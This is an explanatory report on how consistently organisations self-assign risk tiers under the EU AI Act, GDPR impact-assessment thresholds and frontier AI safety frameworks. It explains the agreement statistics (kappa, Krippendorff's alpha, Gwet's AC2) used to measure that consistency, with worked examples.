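# Consistency of self-assigned risk tiers across organisations using the same framework

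## What a self-assigned risk tier is and what consistency means

Many rules for artificial intelligence and personal data classify systems by risk, and many of them leave the classification to the organisation that builds or uses the system. The class it picks determines its duties. Because nobody outside the organisation approves the choice beforehand, two organisations with nearly the same system can end up with quite different duties.

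Suppose two firms sell CV-screening software in the European Union. Both tools extract skills, degrees and past jobs from CVs and store them in a form recruiters can search. When a recruiter enters a job's requirements, both list the candidates, with the closest matches first. The first firm classes its tool as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, and prepares for the duties that follow. The second describes its tool as a searchable database and classes it as not high-risk. Each can cite the European Commission's *Employment* page of official examples for the Act, where the Commission classes a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters as high-risk but exempts one that organises CV information in a database for recruiters to search.

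A risk tier is one of a small set of ordered classes into which a framework sorts systems, each with its own duties or safeguards. The framework may be a statute, a government questionnaire or a company's own policy. A tier is self-assigned when the organisation that builds or uses the system decides it without prior outside approval. The assessor is whoever makes that judgment, which can be a whole organisation, a legal team or a single product manager.

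Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to result in a high risk to people. The organisation itself judges whether its plans reach that level, in a screening step called the threshold analysis.

The AI Act bans some practices and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include systems for listed uses such as recruitment. A provider, roughly the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, may exempt such a system if it poses no significant risk of harm. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that exemption depends on the provider's self-assessment. The two CV firms still have time to revise their assessments. According to *Workplace AI* (Komsitsky,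 Whinder and Hill Smith, 2026), lawmakers have moved the start of the high-risk rules for workplaces from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Frontier safety frameworks are policies that developers of the most advanced AI models set for themselves and publish. Each framework links dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, to safeguards the developer says it will have in place. The developer sets the capability thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them.

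### The steps of a tier judgment

In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, a legal analysis of the AI Act, Gil Gasiola describes classification as two steps: deciding whether something is an AI system under the Act, then assigning it a risk level, which determines the rules that apply. Finding where two assessors disagree requires a finer division, so we use the seven steps below, which occur in some form in most frameworks. Much of the evidence on how these steps go wrong comes from *Self-Service or Not?* by Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in which 78 practitioners at one large industrial company classified AI systems with a web tool. The study recorded where the practitioners got stuck but did not measure whether they agreed with each other.

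1. Decide what the system is. The assessor settles whether the framework covers it at all, and where it begins and ends. The practitioners often found it hard to tell whether their software met the Act's definition of an AI system. Boundaries cause trouble too. A vendor that assesses its CV reader and its ranking module separately may find the reader harmless, whereas the Commission's draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

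2. Describe its use. Under the Act the tier follows from the purpose that the provider intends, so the description carries much of the result. "Searchable database" and "candidate ranking" can describe the same code. People with broad or unfinished products struggled here, and several considered how someone might misuse their system when the question was about its intended use.

3. Apply the criteria. For recruitment tools the Commission draws a line between describing applicants and evaluating them: sorting degrees into standard categories is description, while a score for how well someone fits the job is evaluation. Other terms are harder. "Safety component" has one definition in the AI Act and another in the EU's machinery rules, and an engineer who knows the machinery rules may misread the Act without noticing.

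4. Weigh the evidence. The Commission gives the example of a background-check tool whose output a caseworker formally reviews, although in practice recruiters may drop the flagged candidates before anyone opens their files. An assessor who reads the procedure manual and an assessor who watches the recruiters will come away with different facts.

5. Compare with a threshold. In a scored questionnaire the threshold is a number. In the AI Act it sits largely in an adverb, since the exemption is for systems that do not "materially" influence a decision, and the Commission's draft also uses "appreciably" and "meaningfully". Two assessors can agree on every fact and still set the bar at different heights.

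6. Name the tier. Even the list of tiers is open to dispute. The Commission's well-known pyramid has four levels, from unacceptable to minimal risk. Schnitzer and colleagues kept four, added an outcome for systems outside the Act, and let a system be high-risk and limited-risk at once. Gil Gasiola denies that limited risk is a level at all and adds a "non-high risk" level for systems that escape through the exemption.

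7. Accept its duties. A tier has no effect until somebody acts on it. A provider that claims the AI Act exemption still has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. It could skip both, just as a provider that names the higher tier could comply thinly.

A difference in the early steps tends to determine the later ones. If the second CV firm has described its product as a database, it is unlikely to ask how much its ranking influences recruiters. But assessors can also disagree on an intermediate step and still reach the same tier. The Commission's own draft exempts the searchable CV database as a "narrow procedural task" while citing the lettered point of the article that covers preparatory tasks. The tool is exempt on either ground, but the choice of ground matters because an assessor will carry it over to the next case.

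### Agreeing, being right, and differing for good reason

Reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same case the same tier, and validity is the degree to which the assigned tier is correct. If every vendor of CV-ranking software classified its product as not high-risk, reliability would be perfect, but on the Commission's reading all of them would be wrong.

An agreement rate cannot, by itself, distinguish accurate assessors from inaccurate ones. Suppose a framework has two tiers, and two assessors working independently each find the right tier with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.68 whether *p* is 0.8 or 0.2. Statistics that correct for chance agreement have the same limitation.

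Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two assessors put the same case in different tiers, at least one of them is wrong. With only two tiers, exactly one is wrong, so a pair that disagrees on 32% of cases cannot have an average accuracy above 84%, however their errors are related. Errors usually are related. Vendors that use the same law firm or industry template tend to make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement without improving their accuracy.

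All this assumes that a right tier exists. For the two CV firms, the Commission's draft guidelines point fairly clearly to the high-risk tier. They place there any tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, finds matching profiles and produces a shortlist, and they allow no exception. On that reading, the second firm has made a mistake. But the guidelines are still a draft, and a companion chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), notes that guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, the validity of the tiers assigned in hard cases will remain open to argument, though their reliability can be measured.

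The correct tier under a framework may also be a poor guide to actual danger. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) write in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) that no list of high-risk systems can name every system that poses substantial risks. Validity here means only that the assessor applied the framework correctly.

Some differences between organisations' tiers are correct. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the tool only turns them into text. It is high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself, because it then helps to decide who can apply successfully. Two vendors of "AI job description software" could therefore report different tiers and both be right. The people exposed can also differ. In data protection,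 the scale of the processing matters, so a hospital chain and a single doctor might use the same software and reach different answers about whether they need a DPIA.

A difference in tiers is justified when it traces back to a fact about the system, its use or the people exposed to it, and the framework gives weight to that fact. Under the Commission's draft, for example, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement, so a vendor cannot justify a lower tier just by saying that a human checks every result. Human review counts only so far as it helps to show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

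A tally of published tiers is therefore weak evidence about consistency. If 60% of recruitment vendors declared their tools high-risk and 40% did not, the split might reflect different products, different readings of the law, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers use identical-case tests, in which several assessors independently rate the same cases. Any differences in the ratings must then come from the assessors.

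### Three senses of "the same framework"

Organisations can share a framework by using the same rule text. Every provider in the EU, for example, works from Article 6 of the AI Act, but each interprets it independently. Consistency means that similar cases get the same tier, and organisations can disagree at any of the seven steps.

A shared scoring tool constrains assessors more tightly. It is a questionnaire with fixed answers that are converted into a tier by adding up points or following a decision tree. Some governments give one to their agencies, and Schnitzer and colleagues built one for the AI Act as a web tool. Identical answers always produce identical tiers, so assessors can no longer differ over where the threshold lies or what to call the result, but they can still disagree about the answers. One question in the AI Act tool is whether the system directly interacts with a natural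 person, and participants were unsure what "direct interaction" meant. Two of them could answer differently in good faith, and neither result would show that the answer was uncertain.

Frontier AI developers share only a duty, legal or self-imposed, to write their own tiers. One developer's "level 3" and another's "high" come from separate documents with different wording, so comparing the labels is not useful. Consistency here has to mean that two models with similar dangerous abilities would have comparable safeguards. This is harder to establish, because somebody first has to translate one company's thresholds into the other's.

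### Whether to insist on consistency

The most immediate reason to want consistency is fairness between competitors. The first CV firm will pay for documentation, testing and oversight that the second avoids, and a customer comparing prices will see only that the second tool is cheaper. A draft of the AI Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, aims for uniform protection of people's rights as well as uniform obligations for businesses. Protecting rights is at least as important, because a job applicant does not choose the employer's software and will rarely know its tier, yet the tier decides whether the law requires anyone to design human oversight into the tool that ranks the application.

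Published tiers also lose their meaning if each organisation defines them differently. The Commission encourages buyers of AI systems to look up claimed exemptions in the EU database as part of their own checks. An entry is useful only if vendors mean roughly the same thing by "not high-risk".

Firms also have a financial reason to care which tier they choose. As Gil Gasiola points out, a wrong classification can hurt a firm in both directions, through liability and fines if the tier is too low and through needlessly strict rules if it is too high. The burden of the higher tier is certain and immediate, however, while the penalty for the lower one depends on an authority noticing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration duty for exempted systems, which it estimated would have saved at most 1,485 companies about €100 each. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would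 tempt providers to claim the exemption "without critical analysis", and added that interpretations of the provisions already differ. This is a forecast, with no count of providers who have done so, but the reasoning is sound. It also suggests that the damage may not show up as inconsistency, because if every firm leans towards the cheaper tier, their tiers will agree very well.

There is a reasonable case for tolerating some variation. A provider knows what its system was built to do, what data it uses and how customers work with it, while an outside authority would have to learn all this before judging. Requiring prior approval for every system would be slow, and most of the effort would go to harmless systems. The Commission defends the AI Act exemption on similar grounds, as a way to secure "case-specific proportionality".

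A crude enough rule would make perfect agreement easy, but the classifications would be less valid. "Every tool that touches a job application is high-risk" leaves almost nothing to interpret, yet it would include software that schedules interviews or sends an email confirming that an application has arrived, both of which the Commission exempts. For frontier models, another concern is that a common set of thresholds, fixed too early, would commit everyone to one group's guess about which capabilities matter.

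These arguments justify differences that come from knowing more about a system. They don't justify two assessors reaching different tiers from the same file, or a vendor wording its product description with the duties in mind. A product team may also know its system without knowing the rule. Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that accurate classification requires legal, technical and domain expertise together, and a product team may well have only part of that.

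An outsider can reasonably ask for the reasoning behind a self-assigned tier. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that claims the exemption should record the system's purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The second CV firm, for example, would have to explain in writing why listing the closest matches first is not ranking.

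## Measuring how far assessors agree

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of systems that two assessors place in the same tier. It is easy to understand and worth reporting, but when most systems are plainly harmless, it can be high even if the assessors have quite different ideas of what makes a system high-risk.

Suppose two organisations each rate the same 100 systems as "high" or "not high". Both rate 85 systems "not high" and 5 "high". They disagree on the other 10, with each organisation rating 5 of them "high". They agree on 90% of all the systems, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them rated "high".

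### Correcting for chance

An assessor who is unsure about a system may pick a tier more or less at random, and with few tiers to choose from, two such assessors will often pick the same one. As Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, explains, matches of this kind have nothing to do with the system and so are no evidence of reliability. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two assessors that dates from 1960, takes them out:

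kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two assessors' ratings would match if each kept its own overall rate of "high" ratings but assigned them independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when agreement equals this baseline, and negative when agreement is below it.

Each organisation in the example rated 10 systems "high" and 90 "not high", so:

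- expected agreement = (0.90 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.82
- kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

Now take a second pair of organisations and a different 100 systems, where high-risk ones are common. They agree on "not high" for 45, agree on "high" for 45, and again split evenly on 10. Agreement is still 90%, but each organisation now uses the two tiers equally often:

- expected agreement = (0.50 × 0.50) + (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.50
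- kappa = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

The ten disagreements count more against agreement when the high tier is rare. Two organisations that each answer "not high" nine times in ten would disagree on only 18 systems by chance, so 10 disagreements are more than half of what chance would produce. In the balanced set, chance would produce 50, so 10 is only a fifth.

The same thing happens when the assessors are equally good in both settings. Suppose two assessors work independently and each gives the right answer 90% of the time, on high-risk and harmless systems alike. They will agree on 82% of cases whatever the mix, but their kappa will be 0.64 if half the systems are high-risk and 0.39 if one in ten is. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases, and high-risk tiers are usually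 meant to cover less than the remaining 40%. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the high tier was about equally common in both.

Kappa is almost uninformative when nearly every item receives the same rating. The appendix to *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review that scored AI models for mapping and satellite data, includes an attribute on which two raters agreed for 13 of 14 models. Kappa was 0.00 because nearly every model had the same score. On another attribute, the raters agreed for all 14 models. The appendix again reports 0.00, but kappa is undefined when both raters put every item in the same category, because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

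Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. For risk tiers it is partly a defect, which is how many statisticians treat it, and partly useful information. Agreement on the high tier alone, called positive agreement, is twice the number of systems both assessors rated high, divided by the total number of high ratings they gave. For the first pair that is 10 out of 20, or 50%. When one of these organisations puts a system in the high tier, the other does so only half the time. The low kappa is at least a sign of this disagreement, which the 90% figure obscures.

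### Ordered tiers and larger groups

Many frameworks have more than two tiers, and a gap of one tier is usually less serious than a gap of three. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close. With four ordered tiers, linear weights count ratings one tier apart as 0.67 of a match, two tiers apart as 0.33 and three tiers apart as 0. Quadratic weights give 0.89, 0.56 and 0 for the same gaps. These weights apply to both observed and expected agreement, and the rest of the kappa formula stays the same.

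The choice of weights matters more for legal tiers than for a scale of film ratings. In the Commission's pyramid, limited risk and high risk are adjacent, but most of the AI Act's duties begin at high risk. Quadratic weights would give a disagreement between these two tiers 89% of the credit for full agreement. Weights based on the difference in duties would be more defensible, though they would need a separate justification for each framework. With only two tiers, the choice of weights makes no difference because every disagreement gets zero credit.

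Krippendorff's alpha, which studies of AI Act classification also use, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha pools all the ratings and calculates how often two values drawn at random from the pool would differ. For the first pair of organisations, the pool holds 200 ratings, 180 "not high" and 20 "high", so two random draws differ 18.1% of the time. The observed disagreement is 0.100, so alpha is 1 − 0.100/0.181, or 0.45, almost the same as kappa. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers agree on six items out of ten and alpha is only 0.095. Alpha's practical advantage is that it works for any number of assessors, for ordered tiers (using a distance between tiers instead of a simple match), and for data with gaps, so a study can use it when twenty organisations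 have each rated only some of the cases.

### Gwet's AC2 and the dispute over chance

Chance agreement cannot be observed directly, so each statistic assumes a model of it, and the models differ. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* summarises the criticism that kappa's model treats assessors as if they were always guessing. If two experts rate most systems "not high" because most systems really are harmless, kappa still attributes much of their agreement to chance.

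The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed two alternatives to kappa, AC1 for unordered categories and AC2 for weighted, ordered ones. Both have the same general form as kappa but differ in expected agreement. For two tiers, AC2 reduces to AC1, and expected agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of "high" ratings. For the first pair, expected agreement is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, and AC2 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. For the second pair, AC2 is 0.80, so it ranks the two pairs in the opposite order from kappa.

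| | High tier rare | Tiers balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both "not high" / both "high" / split | 85 / 5 / 10 | 45 / 45 / 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on "high" | 50% | 90% |
| Agreement on "not high" | 94% | 90% |

However, AC2 does not fix kappa's problems. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that AC1 can be well above zero even when assessors rate independently, provided they strongly favour the same ratings. For example, two organisations that each flagged 10% of systems at random would agree on 82% of them, giving an AC1 of (0.82 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.78 and a kappa of zero. A regulator who saw only the 0.78 might think the framework was working.

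Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main statistic before seeing the results, and to publish it with the raw agreement and the frequency of each label. This is sensible because a researcher who chooses afterwards can report either 0.44 or 0.88 for the same 100 systems. For self-assigned tiers, publishing the full table of ratings would be even better, because anyone could then recompute every statistic.

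### What different study designs can show

All of these statistics need several ratings of the same case. An identical-case test supplies them by giving every organisation the same files, as banking supervisors do with test portfolios. The result depends heavily on the choice of files. Agreement will be low if the systems are borderline and high if they are obvious, and a set with many high-risk systems will produce a higher kappa than assessors of the same skill would get in the field. Assessors in a test also have nothing to gain from choosing the cheaper tier, and they read a description somebody else has written, whereas in practice a provider writes its own.

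Most available data come from organisations rating their own systems. The system descriptions and incentives are real, but each system has only one rating, so researchers cannot calculate agreement, and ratings may differ because the products differ as well as because the assessors' judgments do. Researchers can compare systems with the same recorded purpose and users, but the assessors also produced those records.

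Comparing the share of systems that each organisation puts in the high tier takes even less work, but it is an even weaker measure of agreement. In the first example above, both organisations rated 10% of systems "high" but agreed on only half of those systems. They could have had the same shares with no "high" systems in common, and kappa would then have been −0.11. Unequal shares are informative only if the organisations rated the same systems. If one puts 10 of 100 systems in the high tier and the other puts 30 of the same 100 there, they must disagree about at least 20.

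An identical-case test with several organisations can also show where the differences come from. If the framework produces a score, or if tiers can reasonably stand in for numbers, the spread in the ratings divides into three parts:

total variance = case variance + organisation variance + residual variance

Case variance arises because some systems merit higher scores than others. Organisation variance reflects general strictness, as when one firm scores everything a little higher than the rest. The residual is everything else, including carelessness and a firm's own reading of a particular case. The intraclass correlation, which James (2026) sets out in *Counting on Consensus*, is the share of the total variance that comes from the cases. One of its several versions measures only whether assessors rank cases alike, so two firms would agree perfectly even if one always scored a level above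 the other. Where duties depend on the level, absolute agreement is the right version.

Splitting the variance shows what kind of remedy might help. If most of it comes from some firms being generally stricter than others, a shared set of reference cases could bring them into line. If most of it is residual, the firms probably read particular criteria differently, and the wording of those criteria needs revising.

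Recruiting all the assessors from one company is easier, but it overstates agreement between organisations. Colleagues share a legal department, training materials and a house view of what "materially influence" means. The company's general strictness and its reading of each case are therefore the same for all of them and can't show up as disagreement. In an invented example, real differences between cases account for 50% of the variance in assigned tiers, organisations' general strictness for 10%, their particular readings of cases for 20%, and individual assessors for the remaining 20%. Reliability between organisations, meaning the share of variance that comes from real differences between cases, is then 0.50. In a study inside one company, strictness doesn't vary and the company's readings are mistaken for real differences between cases, so the measured reliability is (50 + 20) / (50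 + 20 + 20), or 0.78.

The bias can also go the other way, because an organisation may have three people discuss a hard case and a lawyer check the result, which would make its final tiers more consistent than any one employee's. Schnitzer and colleagues studied 78 practitioners at one company, so their study could not have shown how far companies agree even if it had measured agreement.

The number of organisations matters as well as the number of cases. Klein explains that a study samples both cases and raters, and notes that earlier work mostly neglected the sampling of raters. Gwet's method for estimating how much a result depends on the choice of raters requires at least three raters. Even if two firms rated a thousand systems, the study would give little idea of how a third firm would rate them.

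### Two rubric tests from 2026

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) tested a rubric, a guide that describes what earns each score, for security controls such as version pinning and incident response. Two assessors separately scored 15 controls from 0 to 3 in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM, for a total of 30 control instances. Both looked at the same frozen copy of each project, and the researchers had listed the files that could count as evidence for each control. A control scored 0 if those files were missing or did not show it.

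The two assessors gave the same score in 60% of instances and came within one level of each other in 96.7%. Kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. Huang and colleagues conclude that such small differences are unlikely to dominate the framework's final outputs, which combine many controls. That may be right for their framework, but it would not hold for one that imposed a duty based on a single score. If a score of 2 or more triggered the duty, the assessors' published scores would lead to different answers on whether it applied in 5 of the 30 instances.

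The two assessors were about equally strict, with average scores of 0.93 and 1.03, so almost all of their disagreement came from how they read particular controls. On vulnerability scanning, the first assessor gave KServe 0 and the second gave it 2, but the first scored vLLM higher than the second did. Huang and colleagues found that disagreements clustered where a project's documentation described a practice but no file proved that anyone enforced it. A list of permitted files ensures that both assessors look in the same place, but they can still differ on how much credit to give a documented practice without proof of enforcement.

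Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, had eight people from universities and industry rate 25 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Everyone rated the same five threats, and each half of the group rated ten of the others, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters answered 21 questions about each threat rather than choosing a severity band themselves. The researchers calculated a score from the answers and converted it to a band, which matched the reference band in 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%).

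That is a good result, but one rater had set the reference bands, so a match shows agreement with that person and not necessarily a correct answer. The bands are also wide, with the medium band running from 4.0 to 6.9. Ten of the 21 answers are factors scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and moving one of them from 0 to 1 changes the final score by about half a point. Raters can therefore differ on several answers and still land in the same band. This is an argument for calculating tiers from many small judgments, but it also means that the 92.5% is weak evidence of agreement on the answers themselves.

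The eight raters had more help than most assessors get. The questionnaire specified which system design to assume for each threat, and the raters first worked through two calibration examples that did not count towards the results. Fixing the evidence and the design removes disagreement about what the system is and which facts matter. Calibration examples show assessors how to apply the rubric's terms, though they can also teach everyone the same mistake. Menzner and Leidner recommend adding counterexamples to distinguish each class from neighbouring ones. Neither test included a group without these aids, so the size of their effect is unknown. Comparing 60% with 92.5% would not reveal it, because the two rubrics differ too much. Organisations that collect their own evidence and have no worked examples would probably agree less.

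For comparison, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 390 pairs of ratings, in which volunteers with a background in AI research scored reports of social-impact evaluations by AI developers and by third parties. The two ratings matched exactly in 85.4% of pairs and were within one point of each other in 96.2%. The second figure is almost the same as in the test by Huang and colleagues, although exact agreement there was 25 percentage points lower. On a four-level scale, agreement within one level is too loose a measure to distinguish a fairly reliable rubric from a shaky one.

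### Verbal labels and legal duties

Researchers often translate these numbers into words. The usual scale comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary, though they recommended them as a guide. Under another common convention, 0.80 is good and values from 0.667 are enough for tentative conclusions.

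The label given to a level of agreement depends on the statistic used as well as on the assessors. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters' decisions matched those of a senior rater 91% and 94% of the time. Their kappas were 0.63 and 0.71, which count as "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, while AC1 for the same decisions was 0.89 and 0.93, or "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply these labels to AC1, since they were meant for kappa.

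A label also hides uncertainty. Aviv and colleagues report an AC2 of 0.984 and an alpha of 0.802 for their severity bands, but the 95% interval for alpha runs from 0.520 to 0.978, or from "moderate" to "almost perfect". They acknowledge that the 0.61 benchmark they set for AC2 has not been validated for that statistic. Klein describes a more cautious practice of claiming only the highest label that the data support with 95% confidence.

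These conventions don't establish how much agreement a legal duty needs, because that depends on the consequences of disagreement. In the first example, agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.44 whichever systems really are high-risk. If all 15 systems that either organisation called "high" are high-risk, each organisation has missed a third of them (five), and the people exposed to those systems go without the protection the law intended. If only the five that both called "high" are high-risk, nobody has lost any protection, but each organisation has taken on heavy duties for five systems that don't need them.

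A regulator could set the standard for the high tier specifically, for instance that when one competent organisation rates a system "high", another should do so nine times out of ten. If two organisations each rate 10 of the same 100 systems as "high", they would have to agree on nine of those and disagree on only two systems overall. That means 98% overall agreement and a kappa of 0.89. A test would also need many high-risk cases, since with only ten, one or two changed ratings could decide the result. A looser standard may be good enough for a light duty such as registration, or where someone outside the organisation is likely to catch errors. It is harder to defend for human oversight of a hiring tool, because rejected applicants are in no position to catch a mistake.

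## High risk in data protection impact assessments

Organisations have assigned themselves risk tiers under the GDPR since May 2018, so data protection offers a longer record of the practice than the AI Act does. The GDPR uses "high risk" for two judgments. First, in the threshold analysis, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data) judges whether the risk is high enough to require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Second, at the end of the DPIA, it judges whether the risk remains high despite its safeguards. If so, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

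A controller can therefore fall into one of three tiers: no DPIA, a DPIA after which it may go ahead, or a DPIA followed by consultation. The lowest tier takes the least work to reach and leaves the least paperwork to compare.

### When a controller must carry out a DPIA

Article 35(1) of the GDPR states the general test. The controller considers the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, a word that covers almost anything it might do with personal data, and pays particular attention to new technologies. Article 35(3) then names three cases that always need a DPIA:

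- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of special categories of data, such as health data or political opinions, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area

The GDPR gives no number for "large scale" or "extensive". *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) cites Demetzou's argument that the law never properly defines "high risk" and that threshold analyses suffer as a result.

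In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines with nine criteria for judging whether processing is likely to be high risk. Under the guidelines, processing that meets two of the criteria usually needs a DPIA, but meeting one can be enough. A controller whose processing meets two may still decide against a DPIA if it records its reasons.

The table below applies the criteria as they appear in the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) to an invented retailer that uses CV-ranking software on 8,000 applications a year. Its recruiters make the final choice but rarely look below the top twenty names.

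| Criterion | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decisions with significant effects | No, a recruiter decides | Yes, recruiters rarely look past the top twenty |
| Systematic monitoring | No | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | No, the retailer doesn't ask for any | Yes, some CVs mention illness or union work |
| Large scale | No, 8,000 is a tiny share of jobseekers | Yes, 8,000 people every year |
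| Matching or combining datasets | No | No |
| Vulnerable people | No, adults apply freely | Yes, applicants can hardly refuse |
| Innovative technology | No, the product is well established | Yes, it is new to this retailer |
| Keeps people from a right, service or contract | No | Yes, a low rank can cost someone a job |
| **Criteria met** | **1** | **7** |

Some of the broad answers are hard to justify, but the two assessors could give all of these answers about the same software. The retailer's case may not depend on the count. If the ranking in effect decides who gets an interview, the processing probably falls under the first case in Article 35(3). Whether the ranking does this depends on how far recruiters rely on it, and the assessors in the second row disagree on that same point.

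A dispute over one criterion matters most when few others are in doubt. Suppose one criterion clearly applies, and two assessors each accept any doubtful one half the time, with every answer independent of the others. They disagree on whether a DPIA is required in 50% of cases if one criterion is doubtful, 22% if three are, and 3% if six are, as in the table. The rate falls because each assessor needs to accept only one of the doubtful criteria. But an assessor's answers are unlikely to be independent. Someone who reads "large scale" narrowly to save work will probably read "vulnerable" narrowly too, so a split like the retailer's is more likely than it would be with independent answers.

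National lists settle some cases. Each country's authority must publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA, and it may publish another of processing that doesn't. Because these lists can differ, a company that works in two countries can find its processing on one country's list but have to apply the criteria in the other. Even a clear list only helps if the assessor recognises that it covers the company's project.

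Assessors still found this first step hard after the guidelines came out. Zarrabi, Wagner and Boiten (2023), in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment*, held focus groups with privacy professionals in January 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, and again in November 2019. Identifying high-risk projects was a new theme in the second round. Participants could name the main warning signs, such as sensitive data or vulnerable people, but did not find it easy to decide which projects qualified.

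Checklists can also fail before the assessor reaches any hard question. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. One privacy engineer said that someone who doesn't understand a process well can fill in the screening form wrongly and make the project look harmless. A consultant warned against broad yes-or-no questions. If asked whether a project uses personal data, a team may answer no because it doesn't think of its data that way, and the screening ends there. The consultant preferred to ask about specific categories, such as names and biometric data, which are harder to overlook.

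### What screening rates can show

Hansen and colleagues surveyed people who work on DPIAs between 6 March and 1 April 2025 and received 29 usable responses. Of the respondents, 45% said their organisation carries out a full DPIA for about a quarter of the processes it screens. Another 24% said half, and 24% gave a share that the paper prints as "three-thirds", presumably meaning three-quarters. The remaining 7% (two respondents) reported a DPIA for every process.

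Organisations may well apply the threshold differently, but this variation doesn't establish that they do. Organisations that apply it identically can also report very different rates. Suppose two organisations each have 30 high-risk projects a year and identify all of them correctly. The first screens all 120 of its projects and takes 25% to a DPIA. The second screens only 60, because its IT department removes the obviously harmless ones beforehand, and takes 50% to a DPIA.

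The respondents also came from different sectors, with 45% working in commercial services, 34% in public services and 21% in education and research. A hospital should find more high-risk processing than a software company. A controller may also carry out a full DPIA without having found a high risk. The EDPB's template lists several other reasons for doing one, including a recommendation from the data protection officer (DPO, the person who advises an organisation on data protection) and a wish to build trust. Two respondents' organisations always carry out a DPIA, so the threshold doesn't affect their decision to do one.

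The survey has more detail on how organisations reach the decision. Of the respondents, 86% use checklists and 76% use guidelines, while 55% mentioned discussion in the DPIA team and 45% said that the DPO decides. None involved third parties, such as outside data processors, in the screening. The survey did not collect the checklists, so two organisations that both reported using one could have used quite different lists.

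Twenty-nine people responded, so each accounts for more than three percentage points in the results. Hansen and colleagues recruited through professional networks and social media, and acknowledge that their respondents are probably more involved in data protection than the average member of an organisation. Most worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Smaller firms with nobody assigned to privacy may screen less carefully, or not at all.

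### From a risk to a score

In the DPIA itself, the controller lists what could go wrong for people and rates the likelihood and severity of each risk. It combines the two ratings and compares the result with a cut-off. Then it chooses safeguards, rates the risks again and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

In a common method, which two of the professionals described to Wairimu and colleagues, the assessor rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Suppose the retailer treats 15 or more as high and considers the risk that its software unfairly screens out applicants with career breaks. Everyone rates the severity as 4. The head of recruitment rates the likelihood as 3, which gives 12, but the DPO rates it as 4, which gives 16. If the retailer can't reduce the risk further, it must consult the regulator under the DPO's score but may go ahead without doing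 so under the head of recruitment's.

Multiplying the ratings makes the difference look larger than it is. The two people disagree by one step on one scale, but their scores differ by four points, and no combination of ratings gives 13 or 14. Of the 25 possible combinations, six count as high, and in seven, changing just one rating by one step could move the risk into or out of the high category.

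A disagreement of one step is unsurprising, given how assessors describe their work. In Zarrabi and colleagues' second round of focus groups, participants said that likelihood was harder to rate than impact. One called it "a finger in the wind" exercise, and a DPO described making an educated guess.

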